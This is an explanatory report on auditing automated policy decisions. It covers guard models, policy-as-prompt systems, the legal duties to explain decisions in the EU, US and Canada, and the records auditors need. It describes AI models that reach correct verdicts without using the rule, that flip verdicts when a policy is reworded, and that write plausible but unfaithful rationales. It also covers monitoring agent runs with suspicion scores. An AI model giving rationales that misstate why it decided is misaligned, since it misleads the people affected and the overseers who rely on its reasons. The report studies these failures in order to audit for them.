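# Auditing automated policy decisions: what explanations must show and what generated rationales reveal

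## Automated policy decisions and what an auditor asks of them

A policy is a written set of rules to apply to cases, such as a company's playbook for the contracts it will sign, a platform's content rules, or the statute a welfare agency works from. A policy decision is a finding that one case complies with the policy or breaks it. Software now makes many such decisions, and when it includes a language model, it often produces a written reason as well. An auditor has to judge whether the decisions are sound and how much the written reasons are worth as evidence.

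*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits how long an organisation may keep personal data. A compliance team might turn that principle into a rule that data must be deleted within 90 days, then apply the rule to a firm that kept the data for 400 days.

This decision has five parts. The rule is the 90-day limit. The case facts are what data the firm held and for how long. Rule interpretation turns the words of the rule into conditions that somebody can check in a case. Even this rule needs interpretation, because the 90 days might run from the day of collection or from the day the firm stopped needing the data, and a forgotten backup may or may not count as keeping it. The verdict is the outcome alone, "violation". The rationale is the text a system produces as the reason for its verdict,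 for instance that the firm kept the data 310 days past the limit.

A system that answers "violation" here is right, but it may have compared 400 with 90 or only responded to a description that sounds like misconduct. Sadhu and colleagues give an example in which a guard model (a model that classifies content as allowed or forbidden) flags the case correctly, but still flags it when the rule is removed or replaced with an unrelated one.

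A high accuracy score would not expose this. Suppose every violating case in a test set describes careless conduct and every compliant case describes careful conduct. A system that compares the numbers and a system that responds to tone will then score the same. Their verdicts will differ when the limit changes to 500 days, or when a conscientious firm keeps its data for 95 days. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct verdict looks the same whether or not the system needed the rule to reach it. The problem is older than language models. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier classifier that separated documents about Christianity from documents about atheism with 94% accuracy, using header words such as "Posting" and "Host".

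### Three designs and where interpretation happens

What an auditor can inspect depends on how the developers built the system, and above all on where rule interpretation takes place.

A classifier with fixed categories learns from examples. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a study from Spotify, describes the usual pipeline, in which policy staff write guidelines, human annotators label content by them, and engineers train a model on the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says the model "never actually sees the safety policy". The annotators interpret the policy when they label, and training generalises from their labels. Thousands of labels can average out one annotator's mistake, but annotators disagree. Relabelling old data when the guidelines change is also often impractical, so a model may apply an outdated interpretation for a long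 time. An auditor can read the guidelines and sample the labels, but won't find a sentence inside the model that corresponds to the 90-day limit.

In the design that Palla and colleagues call policy-as-prompt, a language model receives the policy text and returns the verdict itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models anyone can download, works this way. The developer supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a conclusion with its reasoning. Changing the limit from 90 days to 500 means editing one line. The model now interprets the policy internally, afresh for every case, and a team can check that interpretation only indirectly, for example by comparing verdicts with those of human experts. Palla and colleagues warn that small formatting changes, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can alter the output, and that poorly tracked prompt edits make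 decisions hard to audit.

The model also receives more than the policy text. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which instructions from the model's developer rank above those of the organisation that deploys it. An auditor who has obtained the written policy may therefore have only one of several layers, and a higher layer may conflict with it.

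With compiled rules, people or models translate the policy into code or formal logic ahead of time, and a program applies the result. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes such a system, built at Fujitsu Research to check non-disclosure agreements against a company's playbook. In the build phase, a language model turns each piece of guidance into a logical formula, and each condition in the formula into a true/false question. One formula in the paper's worked example marks a clause as non-compliant if the deadline for confirming oral disclosures in writing is longer than ten days. When a contract arrives, a language model performs fact extraction by answering the questions and citing the passages it relied on. A conventional program then evaluates the formula and issues the verdict.

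For the retention rule, the formula would be little more than "days kept > 90". Most of the interpretation happens once, before any case arrives, and produces something a lawyer can read and dispute. But answering the questions still takes some interpretation. To answer whether the firm "kept" the data, for example, a model must decide whether the backup counts.

### Four questions

An auditor needs answers to four questions about a policy decision:

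1. Was the rule in force the one applied?
2. Was it read correctly?
3. Were the facts right?
4. Is the stated reason the one that produced the verdict?

A decision can fail on any one of them and pass the rest.

An Australian welfare system kept cancelling job seekers' payments automatically after parliament had changed the law. Until April 2022, officials were required to reduce or cancel a job seeker's payment after persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. An amendment then made this discretionary, so officials had to consider the person's circumstances first. The agencies' quality assurance missed that the system was still applying the old rule. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 964 people were affected, and that 45 more cancellations occurred after the responsible department had ordered a pause. It concludes that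 the agencies acted contrary to law.

Although no language model was involved, the same lesson applies to testing systems that use one. A system can match its specification perfectly even when the specification is out of date. According to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report*, the department has since commissioned a legal review of decisions against the legislation and a separate assurance review of the IT system against policy and business rules. The legal review should catch an obsolete business rule even if the assurance review does not.

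Misreading is harder to detect, because the model has the correct policy text. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) includes a case in which a model judged whether an AI agent had broken a safety policy by republishing material from a public health website. The researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning. The verdict was "safe" when the policy was in the passive voice, but "unsafe" when "is prohibited from" replaced "must not" or when an exception was moved to the front. Each verdict came with a fluent rationale. The "safe" one described harmless paraphrasing for educational purposes, and the "unsafe" ones described unauthorised use of copyrighted content. The case shows that a sensible-looking rationale can accompany either reading, but it comes from a collection of failures, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

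A British case, also without a language model, shows how an automated decision can get the facts wrong. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit, broadly, to UK residents responsible for a child. To find claimants who had moved abroad, it used matches between benefit records and airline travel data held by the Home Office. The rule was sound and nobody disputed its meaning. But the data recorded intentions to travel, and a person who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland and over the land border could appear never to have returned. In a pilot, HMRC staff had first checked payroll records for signs of continuing UK employment, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC dropped that check for the first full rollout in 2025, opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments at the start of each. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to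 tackle fraud and error* (2026) estimates that only 38% of the cases involved ineligible claimants.

The fourth question is whether the rationale reflects why the system made its decision. The statement "The firm kept the data 310 days past the limit" is true, relevant and correctly calculated, but a system that would have flagged the firm under any rule could also have produced it.

### Different auditors, different conclusions

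*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) uses an established definition of accountability, under which whoever acts must explain what they did and why to a forum, a body entitled to question them and judge the answer. Several such forums examine automated decisions, and they need to reach different conclusions.

Internal auditors work for the organisation and must decide whether its controls work and what to fix. HMRC's internal audit found that no single senior official was responsible for the travel-data programme and that staff had made key decisions at an operational level without enough challenge. One of these decisions was to remove the payroll check, which HMRC thought was too complicated for its temporary staff.

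A regulator must decide whether an organisation met its legal duties, often across a whole class of decisions. The explanations those duties require depend on the applicable law. The Australian Ombudsman is an oversight body, not a regulator, but its finding similarly concerns how two agencies made a type of decision. A court usually hears one person's case and must decide whether the decision was lawful on those facts. The reason for that particular decision may matter a great deal to the court, while the system's average accuracy is of little help.

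Public audit offices examine how a public body ran a programme and what it gained. The National Audit Office concluded that weak governance and risk management had led HMRC to suspend payments for more eligible claimants than necessary, and reported estimated gross savings of £60 million. It expressly did not look at individual claims, so a claimant cannot learn from this kind of audit why her own payment stopped.

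### How systems came to write their own reasons

The first rationales of this line of research were not sentences that a model composed. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a system to select words from its input. One component, the generator, picks a few words from a beer review, and another, the encoder, predicts the rating from those words alone. Training minimises the cost

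‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

where x is the review, y the true rating, and z a string of ones and zeros that marks the selected words. The first term penalises a wrong rating, the second a long selection, and the third a scattered one. For a five-star rating of a beer's look, the right selection is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". In tests on that aspect, 96% of the selected words came from sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance. The prediction really does pass through the rationale in this design, although the generator has read the whole review and its grounds for choosing remain hidden.

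In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) deliberately gave up the link between an explanation and how the decision was made. They recorded people thinking aloud while playing the arcade game Frogger, then trained a network to translate an artificial player's situation and move into similar language. The network explained each move "as if a human had performed the behavior", which need not reflect how the program chose it. The program may pick the move with the highest expected score, while the text describes avoiding cars. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) switched to the word "rationale", partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses. The group acknowledged that it was giving up an accurate view of the decision for speed and accessibility.

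Camburu and colleagues added free-text explanations to a classification task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. A network that saw only the second sentence got 66 of 100 labels right by exploiting patterns in the wording, but it got only about 7 of 100 explanations right. This gave reason to hope that requiring explanations would expose such shortcuts.

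When the model gave the label before the explanation, label accuracy was about 84%, and in a hand-checked sample about 35% of the explanations for correct labels were correct. When it wrote the explanation first and a separate network chose the label from the explanation alone, accuracy fell to about 82%, but the share of correct explanations rose to as much as 64%.

Today's systems show the same contrast between post-hoc rationales, which a system produces after the verdict is fixed, and reasoning traces, which a model writes step by step before its verdict. The trace is more likely to have influenced the verdict, but a language model's input still includes the whole case when it answers, whereas Camburu and colleagues' second network received only the explanation.

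As early as 2020, *WT5?!* presented a language model trained to explain its own predictions. In many cases the model matched people at both classifying and explaining, but the paper acknowledges that it could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". *Towards Transparent AI*, a 2025 survey by Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, lists self-explanation and written-out reasoning among the main current explanation methods, and finds that the gap between convincing explanations and accurate ones has grown with language models.

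### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. For a policy decision, a faithful explanation reports what caused the verdict. Training a model to imitate human explanations favors plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. They consider a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because she will rely on it.

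Their advice on evaluation rules out the most natural form of audit, in which experts read the rationales and mark the good ones. They argue that human judgments of an explanation's quality measure its plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether the explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need it. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, but the highlighting would still give a false picture of how the system worked.

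Nguyen and colleagues see more value in rationales whose faithfulness is uncertain. They argue that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, so even a post-hoc rationale is audit evidence. In their experiments, training models on norm-breaking examples shifted the rationales from safety towards self-interest. This finding is useful for understanding a model, but it does not show whether the reason given in one person's case produced the verdict, which a court may need to know.

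Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against demanding perfectly faithful explanations. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a critic can always find a case where the two differ. They propose asking how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A system's rationales might be reliable for numerical limits such as the 90-day rule but unreliable for rules that depend on what counts as "reasonable" conduct, so an auditor would have to test the two kinds of rule separately.

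## Establish what the law requires to be explained

The law partly determines how faithful an explanation has to be. Some laws require an organisation to give the reasons it acted on, while others require only a description of the part a machine played. Many automated policy decisions are not covered by any of these laws. For instance, a company that uses software to check a supplier's contract against its playbook usually owes the supplier no explanation. An auditor therefore starts by establishing which duties apply, then breaks each one into points that evidence can confirm or refute.

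### The GDPR and the phone contract

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so an auditor should use the text in force on the date of each decision.

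A system can fall under the rule on "solely" automated decisions even if a person handles its output. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the business receiving the score draws strongly on it. A staff member's signature is therefore weak evidence that a decision falls outside the rule. The auditor needs to know how often staff depart from the system's output, and why.

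Lawyers disagreed for years about whether these articles gave people a right to an explanation of the decision in their own case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR mentions such an explanation only in a recital, which is not binding, and that Article 15 requires only a general account of how the system works. Selbst and Powles replied that year that information is meaningful only if people can use it to exercise their rights. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union took a position close to the second view.

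The customer in that case, CK, wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to disclose the logic involved. The firm argued in court that this was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it supplied nothing further after the ruling. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, accepted this as compliance. CK challenged the city's decision before Vienna's administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to disclose.

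The information may also have been untrue. According to the Viennese court, the score and other material that CK received showed very good credit standing, but the profiling used to refuse her the contract had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet had apparently explained a different result from the one that led to the refusal.

The Court held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The controller, the organisation responsible for the processing, must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation must be faithful, and plausibility alone is not enough. If the two results differ, Dun & Bradstreet must explain why.

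The case concerned a score, but the test also applies to a language model. Suppose a lender's model refuses an application and the lender then prompts it to write the reason. Even if the text is fluent and mentions the right facts, it has the same weakness as the score sent to CK unless somebody can show that it describes the procedure that led to the refusal.

Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy the duty either. The Court ruled out both a complex mathematical formula and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation must let the person understand which of their personal data the system used, and the system's complexity does not excuse failing to give one. The Court suggested that in a profiling case it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. CK might have learned, for example,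 that she would have passed had she lived longer at her address. Such a statement identifies a fact that affected the result, but it does not show whether the system interpreted a rule correctly.

An expert appointed by the Viennese court had asked for much more:

- the personal data used for each factor
- the formula
- the value CK received on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value
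- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers

The Viennese court thought that only the listed information would allow anyone to verify the firm's account, but the Court of Justice did not adopt the list as a minimum. Under the ruling, CK is entitled to a true explanation but is not guaranteed the means to check it.

A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or court. That body weighs the interests and decides whether the person may see all of the information or only part of it. An Austrian provision was incompatible with this case-by-case weighing because it excluded access, as a rule, wherever a trade secret was at stake. An auditor who finds refusals citing trade secrets should look for evidence that the authority or a court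 received the material.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, splits its duties between the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. The duties relevant here concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including systems that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or evaluate eligibility for public benefits. Content moderation and commercial contract review are not on the list.

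Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The provider must also supply instructions that cover, where applicable, the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining that output. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and to tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them.

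Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives the affected person a right to an explanation from the deployer. It covers decisions based on output from an Annex III system, except those for critical infrastructure, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions in which a human took part, so it is broader in scope than the GDPR right. It may require less explanation of the logic, since a deployer can describe a system's role without explaining how the system weighed the facts. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, calls the two rights cumulative, but Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the right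 elsewhere.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 13 and 26, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that are products, or safety components of products, under EU safety law. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

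Article 86's effect before December 2027 is less clear. It refers to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but Article 6, which makes those systems high-risk, is in a postponed section. A claimant can argue that the listing is enough, but a deployer can reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. The deployer can also cite the amended Article 111, under which the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must still comply by August 2030, but a private lender could run an unchanged older system indefinitely without complying. An auditor should record the date on which the system's type and model first went on the market, because later units of the same model share its exemption.

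### Statements of reasons on platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online intermediaries, comes closer than the GDPR or the AI Act to requiring decision-makers to explain how they interpreted a rule. Since 17 February 2024, Article 17 has required hosting services, including social networks and online marketplaces, to send users a statement of reasons when restricting their content or accounts for illegality or a breach of the service's terms. The duty covers removal, demotion, and suspension of payments or accounts. It does not cover deceptive high-volume commercial content, which in practice means spam.

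The statement must describe the restriction and the facts and circumstances the service relied on. It must identify the legal or contractual ground and explain why the content falls under it. It must also disclose any use of automated means and tell the user how to seek redress. All this must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible.

"Your post broke our harassment rules" identifies a ground but does not explain why the post falls under it. To comply, the platform would have to add, for example, that the post gave a named person's home address and urged others to visit. An auditor could then check separately whether the facts are correct and whether the platform interpreted the rule correctly. The duty to disclose automation is weaker, because a service can report that software detected and removed the post without explaining how the software reached its result. Larger platforms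 also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database, where outside researchers can see the stated reasons but not the posts.

### Credit denials in the United States

US law has for decades required lenders to give specific reasons for denying credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply whether a loan officer or a model makes the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, sets out the deadlines in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), a chapter of its examiners' manual. A lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A notice of refusal must either state the specific principal reason or tell the applicant they have 60 days to ask for it.

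Under Regulation B, a lender may not say only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant's credit score was too low. The official commentary requires reasons that accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", wording very close to the test the Court of Justice adopted decades later. But a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

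The CFPB issued two circulars on how this applies to AI. In the first, from 2022, it said that lenders cannot excuse non-compliance on the grounds that their technology is too complicated or opaque to understand (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In the second, it required lenders to name the real factor even when it would surprise the consumer (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials*, 2023). The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents (*Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, 2025). It said it was reducing its enforcement and would not prioritize action against firms that departed from the withdrawn guidance.

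The withdrawal left Regulation B's duty to give reasons in place. According to the CFPB's manual, an April 2026 rule changed the provisions on disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, which are separate from that duty. The trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new circular of May 2026 that restates the old position on AI. An auditor should obtain the CFPB's own text before citing the circular, but can base the finding on the regulation either way.

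If a consumer report contributed to the denial, the lender must also identify the company that supplied it, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will also have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or new account, and provide a way to correct errors, Crosman reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend the definition of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

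### Canada's two instruments

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, not private companies. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or assessments related to those decisions, so it can apply to a tool that only scores applications for an official. A department first rates the system's likely impact on a four-level scale, and the rating determines how much the department must do. For higher-impact systems, a person refused a benefit or service should receive a plain-language explanation of the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output and the principal factors behind the decision. This explanation separates the system's output from the official's justification, which helps an auditor see whether the official added anything.

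Guideline E-23, from the federal regulator of banks and insurers, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers the risks of models, including AI models. The regulator expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate their risk, and review and monitor them throughout their use. The guideline does not give refused customers a right to an explanation, but it is useful to an auditor because the institution should have documents to show the regulator about how each model works and where it fails.

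### Who owes what

| Who owes it | To whom | What, and in how much detail | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers making solely automated decisions (GDPR, Arts. 15 and 22) | The person, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in concise and intelligible form | 25 May 2018 |
| Controllers claiming secrecy (GDPR, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*) | The supervisory authority or court | The allegedly protected information, for a case-by-case decision on access | Judgment of 27 February 2025 |
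| Providers of high-risk AI (AI Act, Arts. 12 and 13) | Deployers | A system that can log events, and instructions for interpreting its output | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for product-related systems |
| Deployers of high-risk AI (AI Act, Art. 26) | Affected people; authorities for the logs | Notice that an Annex III system is in use; logs kept for at least six months | Same dates |
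| Deployers of most Annex III systems (AI Act, Art. 86) | The affected person, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper; effect before December 2027 uncertain |
| Hosting services (DSA, Art. 17) | The user whose content or account they restrict | The facts, the rule, why it applies, any use of automation and the means of redress | 17 February 2024 |
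| US lenders (Regulation B) | The applicant | Specific principal reasons, in the notice or on request | In force |
| Banks in Colorado | The customer | Use of AI, the data behind a denial and a way to correct it | 1 January 2027 |
| Canadian federal departments | The person concerned | An explanation that depends on the impact level | April 2020; revised June 2025 |
| Canadian banks and insurers (E-23) | Their regulator | Model inventory, risk ratings, reviews and monitoring | 1 May 2027 |

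### The person's explanation and the auditor's evidence

CK needed a few clear sentences that she could dispute, which a thousand-page model file would not have provided. An auditor needs more than the letter sent to the customer. Checking its explanation requires the formula, the inputs and other people's scores, which is roughly what the Viennese expert requested.

The auditor's access depends on who the auditor is. A GDPR supervisory authority can demand all the information it needs for its tasks. An internal auditor relies on the organisation's own mandate, and on contract terms if the model belongs to a supplier. Retention periods also limit access. Regulation B requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the recorded information used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months after the notice. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs could expire before a slow complaint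 reaches a court.

For a sample of decisions, the duties above come down to these checks:

1. Staff records show whether a person decided or only confirmed the system's output.
2. The explanation refers to the same run, model version and case data as the verdict.
3. The data and factors named in the explanation match what the system received, and no principal factor is missing.
4. A change in the named facts changes the result when somebody runs the case again.
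5. The cited rule was in force, and the stated reason connects its words to the facts of the case.
6. A reader from outside the organisation can tell from the explanation what to dispute.
7. Where the organisation withheld something as secret, a competent authority or court received it.

Only the sixth check can be done from the explanation alone. The law does not require every check in every case. For example, it may allow a US credit notice that doesn't connect any rule to the facts, or a platform's statement that doesn't name the model.

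### The criticism that legal explanations are hollow

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", arguing that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use a right to an explanation. CK's dispute over a €10 contract supports their argument. The Court of Justice was still deciding what Dun & Bradstreet had to explain to her more than five years after an Austrian court had ruled against the firm. But her persistence led to a ruling that applies to controllers across the EU, and regulators can enforce it for people who never complain.

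In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues criticise the technical methods that organisations use to meet these duties. These methods estimate which inputs mattered most to a single output. Different methods, or different settings of one method, can give conflicting answers for the same decision, and often there is no agreed way to tell which answer is right. An organisation that expects a challenge can therefore pick the answer that suits it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues conclude that these methods are unsuited to the law's aims when the organisation's interests conflict with those of whoever receives the explanation.

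Regulation B's commentary allows a small version of this choice by accepting two ways to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 10 for length of residence. People who just passed average 25 and 18, so the applicant falls further short on residence (8 points) than on income (5 points). All applicants average 40 and 20, so the applicant falls further short on income (20 points) than on residence (10 points). A lender that reports only the top reason can give either one without breaking the rule.

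Still, both reasons come from factors the system scored, and an auditor with the scorecard can prove that a third reason is false. A language model that reads a whole application has no scorecard to compare with its stated reason, so Bordt and colleagues' objection is stronger in that case.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan raised a related problem in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). Telling an applicant that a higher income would have changed the result assumes that she can raise her income without changing anything else the model uses, and that the model will be the same when she reapplies. The form of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested for CK has this weakness if she takes it as advice, but it is safer as a ground for disputing the decision. For example, someone refused for "length of residence" can use a lease to show that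 the firm had the wrong date, regardless of how much weight the model gave that factor.

NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets, an advocacy group, criticised new AI guidance from the regulator of US national banks for not addressing the risk that models reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already entitles applicants to the reasons, at least on request, so audits would add more than guaranteed explanations, because they could establish whether the reasons are true, which applicants cannot do from the notice alone.

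## Collect the record and choose which decisions to examine

The Dutch probation service used a risk formula called Oxrec to help estimate whether suspects and convicted people would reoffend, and judges used the results in sentencing. In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors reported that since 2018 the service had been applying the formula meant for convicted people to suspects, and vice versa. It assessed about 44,000 cases a year this way, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). An auditor who read the documentation for both formulas could have missed the swap, because finding it requires a record of which formula was used for each person.

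*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes explainability, which means that people can understand how a system decides, from auditability, which means that an outsider can evaluate the system against set standards. Auditability depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs. A system that nobody can fully explain may still be auditable, so an auditor should ask for these records before reading any rationales.

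### What to keep for each decision

To reconstruct a decision, an auditor needs what the model received, what it returned, and what software or staff did with the output.

| Record | What it lets the auditor rule out |
|---|---|
| Policy version and the dates it was in force | The system applied an old or draft rule |
| Full prompt, including the vendor's instructions | An instruction outside the policy changed the verdict |
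| Any truncation of the rule text | The model never received the clause that mattered |
| Retrieved passages and case documents | The model worked from the wrong clause or incomplete facts |
| Model version and settings | An unannounced update or changed setting altered the result |
| Raw output | Later software, such as a score threshold, produced the verdict |
| Reasoning trace | The reason given to the person contradicts what the model wrote before deciding |
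| Human edits, with names and times | A member of staff changed the verdict or the reason |

A model accepts a limited amount of text, so the software around it may cut a long policy to fit, and this truncation is easy to overlook. Suppose the 90-day retention policy has an exception for data under a court order, but the software drops the last page, where the exception appears. The verdict "violation" then follows correctly from the text the model received, and a rerun with the same input will probably repeat it. Only comparing the policy in force with the text sent to the model will expose the error. Many systems first search a long policy for relevant passages and give the model only those, so a search that misses the exception can cause the same error.

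A vendor may supply a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the trace itself, so the record should state which it contains. Records of human edits depend on access controls. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. An organisation without that knowledge would struggle to prove that nobody had altered a result.

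Privacy rules can also make auditing harder. The Netherlands Court of Audit's earlier report *Understanding algorithms* (2021) describes an algorithm that complied with privacy law partly because its owner did not store the data. The auditors therefore could not check the data after the run or establish whether the algorithm met their ethical standards. Before deployment, an organisation should set a retention period for case data that covers the time people have to complain.

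### When the vendor holds the evidence

The organisation that owes the explanation often lacks much of this record. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot describe an automated decision as a chain of models, data sources, software and human interventions, often under the control of different companies. The deploying company commonly logs an AI service's inputs and outputs, but its logs often omit the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the thresholds that shaped a particular result. Vendors also update hosted models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

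The Dutch auditors met this problem before language models were common. Outside parties managed two of the three algorithms they tested in 2021. The responsible officials assumed that these providers had proper IT controls but could not prove it, at least not at short notice. The Court of Audit found that in one case the minister had no information about the algorithm's quality and referred the auditors to the supplier. The ministry that ran its own algorithm could document every part of the audit. In 2022, the National Office for Identity Data could not independently verify that its outsourced algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly.

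Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, who work at the Court, argue in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* that a public body remains responsible for an algorithm that an outside partner runs. Gemeente.nu reports in *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) that Dutch public bodies still lack a clear view of the systems they buy, and that entries in the national algorithm register are incomplete. The Dutch benefits office still uses an unregistered algorithm that the Court criticised in May 2025, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). An auditor who wants a full list of systems should therefore check contracts and invoices as well as the register.

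Contracts are the place to secure access. Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, the question list of Norway's audit office, asks whether an agency has agreed with its supplier on sufficient logging, backups, change management and access control. For a language model, an auditor should also ask the vendor for:

- the exact model version behind each decision, and notice before it changes
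- the vendor's own instructions to the model, in confidence if necessary
- raw outputs and any processing applied to them
- continued access to old versions for as long as people can challenge the decisions
- a way to run the auditor's own cases through the whole system, including retrieval

If the vendor has retired the version that made a decision, rerunning the case on its successor provides evidence only about the successor. The auditor should report that nobody can reproduce the original decision.

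### Condensing the record of an AI agent

An AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as email and payment systems, leaves a much longer record than a system that only returns a verdict. One run can fill tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read. The organisation may later need to check old runs against a rule written after the agent acted.

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) proposes condensing each run once. A "writer" model, which sees no policy, records the agent's actions and their outcomes in a factual ledger. The researchers tell the writer to leave out judgments so that an early opinion cannot influence later checks. A "reader" model then receives the ledger and one policy, and returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

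They tested the method on 900 runs from three collections. They measured accuracy as the chance that a run that breaks the policy gets a higher suspicion score than one that complies, so guessing would score 0.5. The reader model was significantly more accurate with a prose ledger than with the full run on four of eight sets of policies, and there was no significant difference on the other four. On one set of rules that combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, the model scored 0.777 with the ledger and 0.706 with the full run.

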